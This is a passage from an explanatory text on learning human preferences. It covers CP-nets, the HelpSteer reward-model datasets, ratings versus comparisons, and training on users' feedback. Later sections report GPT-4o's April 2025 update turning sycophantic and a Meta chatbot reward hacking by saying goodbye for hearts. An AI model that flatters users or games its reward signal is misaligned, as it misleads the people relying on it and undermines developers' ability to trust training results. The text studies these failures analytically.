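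Recording hunger would not correct this ranking, because Dan is equally full when he rates both foods. The app would have to record what he just ate. The methods Koren used for slow drift and unusual days would not help much either, since this change affects one food and reverses within hours. If the app serves Dan salmon every evening, its own suggestions become part of the context for his next rating.

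Choosing ahead causes a different difficulty. Read and van Leeuwen reported in 1998 that people choose differently in advance than when they are hungry. Suppose that after lunch on Monday, Dan orders fruit for Tuesday afternoon. On Tuesday afternoon he is hungry and asks for chocolate. A developer who trains on both choices has one label in each direction and concludes that Dan is indifferent between the two.

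One reason to follow Tuesday's choice is that people are poor at imagining hunger, as the Japanese work on real and imagined situations suggests. On Monday Dan may have failed to predict how unsatisfying fruit would be, in which case Monday's label is an error. The case for Monday's choice is that he may have predicted his hunger correctly and ordered fruit because he knew what he would otherwise eat. Monday's label would then record a plan, and a system that followed Tuesday's choice would be helping him break it.

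The system can't tell which explanation is right from the two choices alone. It could ask Dan later which snack he is glad to have had, though not straight after he eats, when he may temporarily like that snack less. If he repeatedly says he wishes he had kept to the fruit, the system has good reason to give Monday's choices more weight. If he is happy with the chocolate, it should treat his advance orders as poor forecasts. Without such evidence, which choice to follow depends on what the software is for. An app that takes orders for immediate delivery should normally follow the present choice, while someone who uses a diet planner has asked for help sticking to earlier decisions. Either way, the system has to store when Dan chose and when he was going to eat.

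### Writing the dependence down

All of these models have to learn from ratings that a preference depends on context, whereas a conditional preference network, or CP-net, represents that dependence as a rule. Goldsmith, Mattei and Sloan (2014), in *Who is Watching You Eat?*, give the example of a restaurant customer who prefers the dining room when he is with his wife and the bar when he is with his mistress. Their network has five variables: his companion, the location, how much he spends, the drink and the food.

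| Situation | Preference |
|---|---|
| With his wife | Dining room over bar; high spending over low |
| With his mistress | Bar over dining room; low spending over high |
| Dining room, high spending | Liquor, then wine, then beer |
| Dining room, low spending | Wine, then liquor, then beer |
| Bar, high spending | Liquor, then beer, then wine |
| Bar, low spending | Beer, then wine, then liquor |
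| Drinking liquor | Steak and dessert |
| Drinking wine | Fish and salad |
| Drinking beer | Appetiser and burger |

Each rule applies when everything else stays the same, and a waiter can work out the customer's best evening by following the rules from the top. When the customer arrives with his wife, the best evening is the dining room, high spending, liquor, then steak and dessert. With his mistress, it is the bar, low spending, beer, then an appetiser and a burger. A model that ignored the companion would average the two sets of preferences and might seat him in the right place only half the time.

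Goldsmith and colleagues value CP-nets because people can read them and they can express more than a fixed list of liked and disliked features. The customer could correct a wrong rule himself, but he would not know which entry of a learned vector to change. The rules also work on his first visit, without ratings from anyone else. Goldsmith and colleagues contrast this with collaborative filtering, and compare the knowledge they want to capture to a waiter's close knowledge of a regular customer.

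The network leaves out how strong each preference is. For example, it doesn't determine whether the customer, when with his wife, would rather spend little in the dining room or a lot at the bar. The first option has the better location and the second the better level of spending, but the network has no rule for weighing one against the other. A factor model would score each evening and so always give an answer, though it might be a bad one. Penalty logic, another method that Goldsmith and colleagues describe, restores some of this information by attaching a penalty to each broken rule. In their example, the penalty is 4 for a meal without fish or meat and 6 for meat without red wine, so if no other rules are broken, the diner would choose pasta over meat with white wine.

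Ordinary CP-nets also assume that preferences are fixed once the situation is known. A probabilistic version instead gives a probability to each possible order of preference. Goldsmith and colleagues give these example values for a customer who is drinking beer.

| Order of preference | Probability |
|---|---|
| Burger, steak, fish | 0.5 |
| Burger, fish, steak | 0.1 |
| Steak, burger, fish | 0.2 |
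| Steak, fish, burger | 0.1 |
| Fish, burger, steak | 0.1 |
| Fish, steak, burger | 0 |

He chooses a burger 60% of the time when all three are available. The table also implies that he prefers burger to steak with probability 0.7, steak to fish with probability 0.8, and burger to fish with probability 0.8. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all three probabilities, because the first two would require the third to be about 0.9.

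Whoever writes the rules still has to know first which circumstances matter. A CP-net for this customer is useless if the restaurant records the weather but not who he is dining with, and it doesn't cover a new dish until someone adds it. Learned factors can predict his reaction to the new dish from other people's ratings. Restaurants in 2014 had neither system for such details. Programs like OpenTable let staff type notes about regular customers as free text, but the software could not search them by keyword. More detailed records could also be misused, and Goldsmith and colleagues interrupt their survey with a story about a contract killer who uses restaurants' data to learn which flavours will hide his poison.

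A developer can combine the approaches by asking people for the few conditions they can state clearly and learning the rest from ratings. If Dan says he never wants grilled salmon, the system can exclude it and use learned factors to rank the other dishes. He then wouldn't be offered it even if the model was trained mostly on ratings from people who like their salmon grilled.

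## HelpSteer2: ratings and comparisons of the same responses

To test whether ratings can replace preference labels, researchers need both kinds of judgement on the same responses. If one group rates easy responses and another compares hard ones, a difference between the resulting reward models could come from the responses instead of the kind of judgement. In 2024 Nvidia released what its researchers believed was the first public dataset to match the two properly. It released the ratings in June as HelpSteer2 and the comparisons in October as HelpSteer2-Preference.

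### Five scores, then a choice

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took 10,681 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and obtained two responses to each. Language models wrote nearly all the responses. About 1,000 human annotators in the United States rated them from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people scored each response, and two more scored it if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness.

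The annotators agreed poorly at first. The team measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises larger disagreements more. For helpfulness, kappa started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the instructions, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest scores for each response. Dropping the responses that annotators still disagreed about raised it to 0.791. Nvidia and its contractor, Scale AI, discarded about half of all the annotations in the process.

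After scoring both responses, the annotators chose between them. Wang and colleagues offered six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and a seventh for pairs in which neither response was valid. They left out a tie option so that annotators would look for small differences. They counted "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3, averaged the three most similar choices for each pair, and rounded to a whole number. They discarded a pair if those three choices were too far apart or their average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 preference labels, two thirds of the number of rated pairs.

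The ratings and comparisons mostly matched. The correlation between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90, and 93.4% of the strong preferences were between responses whose scores differed by 3 or 4 points. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that annotators make finer distinctions when they compare responses than when they rate them on a five-point scale.

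Chance could explain part of the 45.5%, which makes it weaker evidence that annotators can make fine distinctions. If three annotators can't tell two responses apart and call one "slightly better" at random, they will all pick the same response a quarter of the time. Among five annotators, at least three always agree, so keeping the three most similar choices always produces a unanimous label. If a fifth of the pairs had five annotators and the rest had three, which would fit the reported average of 3.41, random choices would produce a "consistent" preference in about 40% of pairs. Chance probably accounts for less than that, because the annotators were presumably doing better than guessing and pairs with equal scores may have needed fewer extra annotators.

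### The matched comparison

Wang and colleagues trained all their reward models from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression models learned to predict the annotators' scores directly, either all five or helpfulness alone. The comparison models used the Bradley–Terry loss in three versions. The regular version ignores the strength of the preference, m. The margin version subtracts m from the score gap, as Meta did for Llama 2. The team's own version, called scaled, multiplies the loss by m:

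loss = −m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the smoked and grilled salmon responses have scores of 2 and 1, and a rater finds the smoked one "much better", so m is 3. The regular and margin losses are again 0.31 and 2.13, and the scaled loss is 0.94. Scaling has the same effect as including the pair in the training data three times. If training widens the gap between the scores to 3, the margin loss is still 0.69, but the scaled loss falls to 0.15. The scaled loss therefore gives strong preferences more weight without requiring a minimum gap.

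The team tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model is right when it scores the better response higher. The table shows accuracy averaged over the benchmark's four categories.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | All five scores | 92.4 |
| Ratings | Helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | Regular | 91.5 |
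| Comparisons | Margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Regular | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Scaled | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Scaled, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best model trained on ratings beat the best one trained on comparisons by 0.3 points. With a test of this size, each model's accuracy has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the difference is too small to favor either format. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters if the training uses everything the annotators recorded. The regular model, which ignored the strength of each preference, scored 1.5 points below the model trained on ratings.

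This result supports substitution by the direct method. Pairing did worse in early experiments. The team calls the results "comparatively lackluster" but gives no figures. They suspect that people have different expectations when they score responses individually.

Training on ratings first and comparisons second worked best, but only with the scaled loss, which raised accuracy from 93.0 to 93.7. The regular and margin losses did not improve on the ratings model. For the last row, the team multiplied the change in the model's weights during the second stage by about 1.5. They chose the exact factor after trying more than two dozen, so part of the final 0.4-point gain may be luck.

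Careful annotation had a much larger effect than the format. In the earlier study, a Llama 3 70B model trained on the original HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per response, scored 66.1% on RewardBench. The same model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. The prompts and responses also differed, but both datasets contained ratings on the same five attributes.

RewardBench results also depended on whether a person or a model had made the judgements. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had supplied the correct answers for some of the hardest chat questions. Nvidia's best model came within 2.2 points of a rival, Skywork-Reward, on the questions that people had labelled, but was 11 to 19 points behind on those that GPT-4 had labelled. Skywork-Reward's training data included GPT-4's judgements, so it may have learned GPT-4's preferences as well as people's.

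### HelpSteer3 and later reward models

By 2025 the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and researchers had found clues in it that gave away the right answers. In the maths questions, for example, right and wrong answers were formatted differently. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore used two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They also collected 40,476 new pairs of responses, some of them to specialist questions in science and programming and to prompts in 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people compared the responses using the same graded options as before and wrote a short reason for each choice, but did not score the responses separately.

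The new tests cast doubt on the gain from combining ratings and comparisons, because the combined model's advantage did not carry over to RM-Bench. This benchmark includes hard pairs in which the worse response is longer or has more formatting. The combined model that had scored 94.1% on RewardBench picked the better response in only 48.0% of these pairs, slightly below chance. A model trained on the HelpSteer2 comparisons alone reached 64.5%, but it started from a newer version of Llama, so the ratings may not explain the gap.

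The best models trained on the new comparisons reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. These were two different models, one trained on the non-English pairs and the other on the English ones. When the team used each to train a chatbot, the English model raised the chatbot's score on a test called Arena Hard from 62.4 to 87.0. The multilingual model, despite its higher accuracy on RM-Bench, raised it only to 69.8. A small lead on a reward-model benchmark is therefore a poor reason to choose a data format. (A language model judges Arena Hard, so its scores are not direct evidence of what people prefer either.)

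Newer reward models often write a critique before they give a score. One such model, trained on the HelpSteer3 comparisons, reached 75.1% on JudgeBench, and averaging 32 of its scores raised this to 78.6%. Each score took over 100 times as much computing as one from a conventional reward model, which is a drawback for training chatbots.

A model can also read both responses and choose between them without scoring either. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, such models scored at most 90.0% on RewardBench. The team suspects that choosing between responses is harder than scoring one because the model has to assess both and then work out which is better. Comparisons can therefore be a good way to collect people's judgements even if the trained model should score one response at a time.

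Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, went back to judging single responses, but with narrower questions. Their method extracts yes-or-no judgements from written feedback, such as "yes" for accurate information or "no" for readable code, which are in effect two-point ratings of named qualities. Raters are more likely to mean the same thing by "no, the code is hard to read" than by a 3 for helpfulness.

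### When different people rate and compare

The HelpSteer2 annotators chose between two responses right after scoring them, so they could easily keep their answers consistent. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, gave the two tasks to different people. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same responses in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 do both tasks on about 42,000 pairs. They then checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison.

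| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings tie, comparison has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Comparison ties, ratings have a winner | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

For people, the formats disagreed on 59% of pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. The formats agreed on 41% of pairs, only a little more than the 33% expected by chance given how common ties and wins were in each.

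Differences between people could also have caused the conflicts, because people disagreed even when they did the same task. Agreement between one person's comparisons and the combined verdict of three others was only 62.7%, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Having a second group rate the same responses would have shown how much disagreement to expect without a change of format. GPT-3.5 did both tasks itself and its answers still conflicted in 58% of cases, but that isn't evidence about people.

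Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, because they had too few human judgements. They used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses from a small chatbot, and asked people to judge the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses side by side, the chatbot won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% with the ratings model, and 45.1% with the comparisons model. When people rated responses individually, the ratings model raised the chatbot's win rate by 5 points and the comparisons model raised it by 4.3.

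Each kind of training data therefore looked better when people judged the results in the same format. But Nvidia's ratings models did just as well as its comparison models on RewardBench, even though RewardBench consists of comparisons, which might have given the comparison models an advantage.

### Judging alone and side by side

The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied why people's preferences reverse when they see two items together instead of one at a time. He called these joint and separate evaluation. In his best-known example, people value two second-hand music dictionaries. One looks new, and the other has a torn cover but twice as many entries. People offer more for the one that looks new when each person sees only one dictionary, but more for the one with more entries when they see both.

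Hsee's explanation is that the number of entries is hard to judge alone. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Suppose the dictionary that looks new is worth 4 points, a torn cover takes off 1 point, and the extra entries are worth 2 points to someone who fully appreciates them. Let w be the weight that a person actually gives to the number of entries. The larger dictionary is then worth

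4 − 1 + 2w = 3 + 2w.

When the person rates the larger dictionary alone, w is close to 0, so it gets a 3 and scores below the smaller one. When the person sees the two side by side, w might rise to 1, which gives the larger dictionary a 5. The order reverses once w is above one half, although neither the dictionaries nor the person's reasons for wanting one have changed.

Factual accuracy may work similarly for chatbots. If a response gives the wrong year for a treaty, a reader who doesn't know the date may give it a 5. If a second response gives a different year, the reader knows that at least one is wrong and can check. A spelling mistake is visible with or without the second response. The comparison is therefore a context, because it changes which features affect the judgement.

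Bansal and colleagues came close to testing this. They collected 1-to-7 scores for responses shown in pairs and compared them with scores on the same scale for the same responses shown singly. The two sets of scores ordered 58% of the pairs differently. The researchers do not specify whether people or GPT-3.5 gave the paired scores, and if the judges were inconsistent, some of these differences would have appeared even if showing responses in pairs had no effect.

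They also looked for features that mattered more in comparisons than in ratings, with mixed results. In one case, they report that people gave higher ratings to denser responses but preferred accuracy when comparing. In another, people comparing responses chose one because it was dense, while people rating it marked it down for its density. Hsee's explanation may still be right, but these examples don't show which qualities of a chatbot's answer are hard to judge without another answer to compare it with.

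HelpSteer2's annotators scored both responses to a prompt one after the other, because the team had found that this produced better-calibrated scores. The annotators therefore had another response in mind, at least when they scored the second one, and could give it a much higher score if they thought it was much better. The match between 93.0% and 92.7% is good evidence that such ratings can replace comparisons, but much weaker evidence that a thumbs up from a user who saw only one response can.

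For accuracy, side-by-side judgements are probably closer than separate ratings to what users would want on reflection, because a user who relies on the wrong treaty date suffers from the mistake whether or not they notice it. But side-by-side judgements may exaggerate the importance of a slight difference in tone, since users normally see only one response and nobody would notice the difference without seeing both.

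### Which format is more reliable?

Some of the best evidence for ratings comes from translation. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked university students to judge 800 machine translations from German into English. Sixteen students rated each translation on a five-point scale. Another 14 compared the translations in 400 pairs and could choose "no preference". A quarter of the items appeared twice, to measure how often the students contradicted themselves.

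The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Standardising corrects for each person's average and spread.

| Agreement | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Different people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Different people, standardised ratings | 0.28 | – |
| Most self-consistent people only | 0.51 | 0.39 |
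| Without the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Before filtering, people agreed with each other about equally in both formats. They were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites the filtered figures, 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, as showing that ratings are more reliable. Those figures include only eight of the people who rated and five of those who compared, chosen with a different cut-off for each group. A fairer reading is that neither format was clearly more reliable, and that standardising the ratings improved their reliability.

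Ratings did have an advantage in training. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on standardised ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to improve a translation system. They measured the results in BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with one written by a person. The system's score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

The advantage of ratings more likely came from the extra information in each one, which was valuable because there were so few of them, than from better human reliability. When the researchers repeated the test with simulated judgements, which were calculated from reference translations and so free of human error, ratings still came out ahead, at 28.2 against 27.8.

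The students may also have been more careful than ordinary users. In an earlier project, Kreutzer and others tried to improve translations of product titles by training on 148,000 star ratings from users of a shopping site. This failed, and the researchers blamed unreliable ratings.

### How much better?

A bare comparison records which response won but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this can make it impossible to choose the best language model, however many comparisons a developer collects. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 points, and model B has slightly better wording on two others, worth 0.2 points each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better by 99.6 points in total.

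The proof uses two developers who agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. One should choose model A and the other model B. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only comparisons must give both the same model, which will be wrong for one of them.

The size of the gap between two responses' Bradley–Terry scores depends on how often people choose one over the other. Nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally large.

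Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, which annotators said took roughly 6–10% longer than simple choices. In one test, people judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone.

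With a full-sized chatbot, the benefits of training on amounts were less consistent. It produced the response people preferred about as often as training on choices did, 51.6% against 51.1%. When the researchers gave more weight to cases where people had said they would pay more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on amounts did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, which would be expected if it puts less emphasis on minor improvements.

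These results do not directly support star ratings. Whitfill and Slocum reject such scales because a 5 is not five times as good as a 1, and they asked about pairs of responses rather than single ones. The amounts are also flawed because nobody had to pay them, and because the researchers divided each person's amounts by the spread of those amounts, which removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

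*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes a better way to use graded choices such as "slightly better" and "much better". The margin and scaled losses assume that the developer knows what these grades are worth, for example that "much better" is three times "slightly better". The new method learns this from the data with ordinal regression, a standard technique for ordered categories. In its usual form,

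P(grade k or stronger) = σ(r_A − r_B − t_k),

where t_k is a learned threshold for grade k. Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "slightly better", 1 for "better" and 2.5 for "much better", and response A scores 1 point more than B. The chance that a rater finds A at least slightly better is σ(1), or 73%. The chance of at least "better" is 50%, and of "much better" 18%. On new pairs, the method came within one grade of the right answer about 85% of the time.

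### The case for each format

When a prompt has several responses, rating each one takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Bansal and colleagues had five responses per prompt, which required five ratings or ten comparisons. They paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each of which they ran in both orders. But a developer doesn't have to compare every pair, since four comparisons are enough to link five responses. With only two responses per prompt, as in HelpSteer2, one comparison replaces two ratings.

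A developer can also reuse ratings in new pairs. If a new model produces a sixth response, one rating places it relative to the other five. Ratings can also help select training examples across different prompts, such as by keeping only responses with a predicted helpfulness above 3. The Bradley–Terry scores from Nvidia's best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and did not correspond to levels of helpfulness in this way. But reusing ratings assumes a stable scale. If the new response is rated by a stricter person, or by someone who has just read an excellent alternative, its place among the others may be wrong.

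The correlation of 0.90 in HelpSteer2 suggests that ratings also show, at least roughly, how strong a preference is. Graded comparisons can show this too, but they bring back some of the problems of a shared scale. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one contractor most often chose "better", while those from another gave mostly weak or conflicting preferences. The second group judged different prompts, so the responses may really have been closer in quality, but the team also suspects that the contractors trained their annotators differently.

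Comparisons don't need a shared scale if people only have to pick a winner. But Kreutzer and colleagues point out that people also have personal biases when they compare, such as always favouring the more literal translation, and that there is no equivalent of subtracting a person's average rating to correct for them. Two bad translations can also get the same "no preference" answer as two good ones.

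Finally, comparisons can make finer distinctions than ratings, especially near the top of the scale, where the people in Bansal's study gave many responses a perfect 7. Averaging several people's ratings can separate some of these responses, for example into a 6.7 and a 6.3, but it costs more and doesn't help if everyone gives both responses a 7. A developer choosing between two excellent chatbots will therefore probably still need comparisons, but ratings can be enough to find seriously wrong answers if the raters can recognise the mistakes.

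## Training on users' ratings: ChatGPT's April 2025 update and Community Notes

Unlike HelpSteer2's paid annotators, chatbot users usually see one response at a time, get no rating instructions and can choose whether to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI used these clicks as part of the training for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. The social network X also relies on volunteers' ratings. It uses them to choose which fact-checking notes to display under posts, but combines them with a latent-factor model instead of counting them.

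### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, acknowledges that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

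OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, or sources of scores, at once. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with other changes, including some involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI had described thumbs ratings as a regular part of training in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the new element may have been their use as a separate reward.

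OpenAI is much less sure about the cause than about the events themselves. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report in either post that it had trained the same model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed.

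Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and a new signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the new signal gets 20% of the weight, the honest answer still leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the developer adds a second signal that favors the flattering answer by the same amount and gives it another 20%, the main reward's weight falls to 60% and the flattering answer leads by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

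OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the problem. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The results looked good, but a model that people reward for flattery would do well on such a test for the same reason it did well in training. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

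### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta ran a more informative experiment, because it trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can add to a Meta AI chatbot response by pressing and holding the response. About 0.1% of responses get a heart.

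The team collected a million responses and included enough with hearts to make up 10% of the set. They then trained a reward model to estimate p, the probability that a response gets a heart, from the response and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. The loss is

−log p if the response got a heart, and −log(1 − p) if it did not.

If the model predicts a 0.2 probability that a response will get a heart, the loss is 1.61 if it gets one and 0.22 if it doesn't. This method can use unpaired ratings, which a pairwise method would discard. But it treats a missing heart as a negative label, although most people who like a response never press anything.

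Han and colleagues combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

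Han and colleagues describe the aggressive version's loss of helpfulness as 16%. This percentage has little meaning because the helpfulness scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which makes their overall level arbitrary. The gap of 0.25 points is easier to interpret. If it were the same on every prompt, the formula would predict that annotators choose the baseline's response about 56% of the time.

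The goodbyes were an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing more of what the reward was supposed to measure. People often use a heart to end a conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

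The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Predicting hearts more accurately would not necessarily fix this, because people may give hearts to false answers they like.

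The team also tested whether labels on single responses are inherently worse for training than pairs. They took an existing set of comparisons, kept one response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking responses than one trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging for replacing pairs with single labels, but these labels came from people who had seen both responses.

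### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Clicks don't show what the people who didn't click thought. Suppose that 70% of users prefer plain answers and 30% prefer effusive ones, and that users give hearts only to the kind they prefer. If 1 in 1,000 of the first group reacts to an answer they like, and 1 in 100 of the second, then showing each kind of answer to 100,000 people produces 70 hearts for plain answers and 300 for effusive ones. Training on hearts would make the chatbot effusive for everyone. Meta's reward model estimates the chance that someone both likes a response and reacts to it.

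Users also give ratings for different reasons. One person who shows a chatbot their short story may want encouragement after a bad week, while another may want to find the story's flaws before sending it to a magazine. The first might give praise a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down. If both asked only "What do you think?", the developer would see contradictory labels for the same response. Han and colleagues add that a reaction at the end of a long conversation may be to something earlier in it rather than to the last message.

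The same person may also judge an answer differently later. Suppose writers ask a chatbot for feedback on their short stories. They rate praise 4.6 out of 5 when they first read it, but 3.0 a month later, after several magazines have rejected their stories. They rate detailed criticism 3.8 at first and 4.2 later. A developer who collects only immediate ratings will train the chatbot to praise the stories.

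The developer could ask a small sample of writers again after a month and use their new ratings to correct the larger set, much as Ono's group combined real and imagined hunger. But the correction has to be separate for each kind of answer. In this example, applying the average change of −0.6 to both kinds would still leave praise ahead, by 4.0 to 3.2.

OpenAI concluded in its first post that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not explain how it would measure it. Han and colleagues examined only one later outcome, whether people kept using the chatbot. New users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that more hearts make people stay. Nor does staying show approval, since a person can return every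 day to a chatbot that encourages a decision they will regret. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term outcomes are much harder to predict from individual responses.

Later ratings are hard to collect from people who have stopped using the chatbot, and they can also mislead. For example, a writer who happens to sell a flawed story may wrongly conclude that the chatbot's praise was accurate. The immediate reaction is probably a better measure of a joke or a few kind words, since the person wanted to feel better then, but a developer has more reason to wait before asking for ratings of advice about money, health or a short story.

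Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still finds thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both could be right, since a thumbs-down may be fairly good evidence of a fault even if a thumbs-up is poor evidence of quality.

### How Community Notes scores a note

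Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An early version of the software selected a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Under that rule, a large group with one political view could get a note displayed without anyone else's support.

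Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced the count with the same kind of formula that the Netflix competitors used:

predicted rating of note n by rater u = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is the overall tendency to rate notes helpful, i_u is the rater's generosity, and i_n is the note's intercept. The factors f_u and f_n are single numbers that represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Community Notes shows everyone the same notes, so it uses only i_n, the part of a note's appeal that viewpoint and generosity do not explain. A recommender would use the whole prediction to choose different notes for different people.

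The software learns all these numbers together by minimising

Σ (actual − predicted)² + 0.15(μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + 0.03(Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²).

The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the software attributes agreement to viewpoint where possible. It receives no labels for raters' politics, but the factors it learns for them closely match their political leaning.

For example, suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and raters on the left have a factor of −1 while those on the right have +1. Minimising the loss for one note alone gives these results.

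| Who rated the note | "Helpful" ratings | Note's factor | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 left, 10 right (one on the right objects) | 19 of 20 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 19 left, 1 right (who objects) | 19 of 20 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 20 left | 20 of 20 | −0.42 | 0.08 |

All three notes would pass the 84% rule. Under the thresholds that Wojcik and colleagues set in 2022, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to be displayed, so only the note with support from both sides would appear.

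The note with 19 supporters on the left gets no credit for quality from their ratings because its viewpoint factor already explains every rating. The prediction is 0.5 + (−1)(−0.5) = 1 for a rater on the left and 0.5 + (1)(−0.5) = 0 for the rater on the right. When all 20 raters are on the left, their approval could be due to either the note's quality or its viewpoint. Because the penalties are unequal, the model attributes five times as much of the approval to viewpoint as to quality.

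Wojcik and colleagues tested the method by showing notes to a sample of Twitter users outside the programme. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The team had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the winner's advantage. In the next survey, which also included notes with scores too low for public display, the reduction was 26%.

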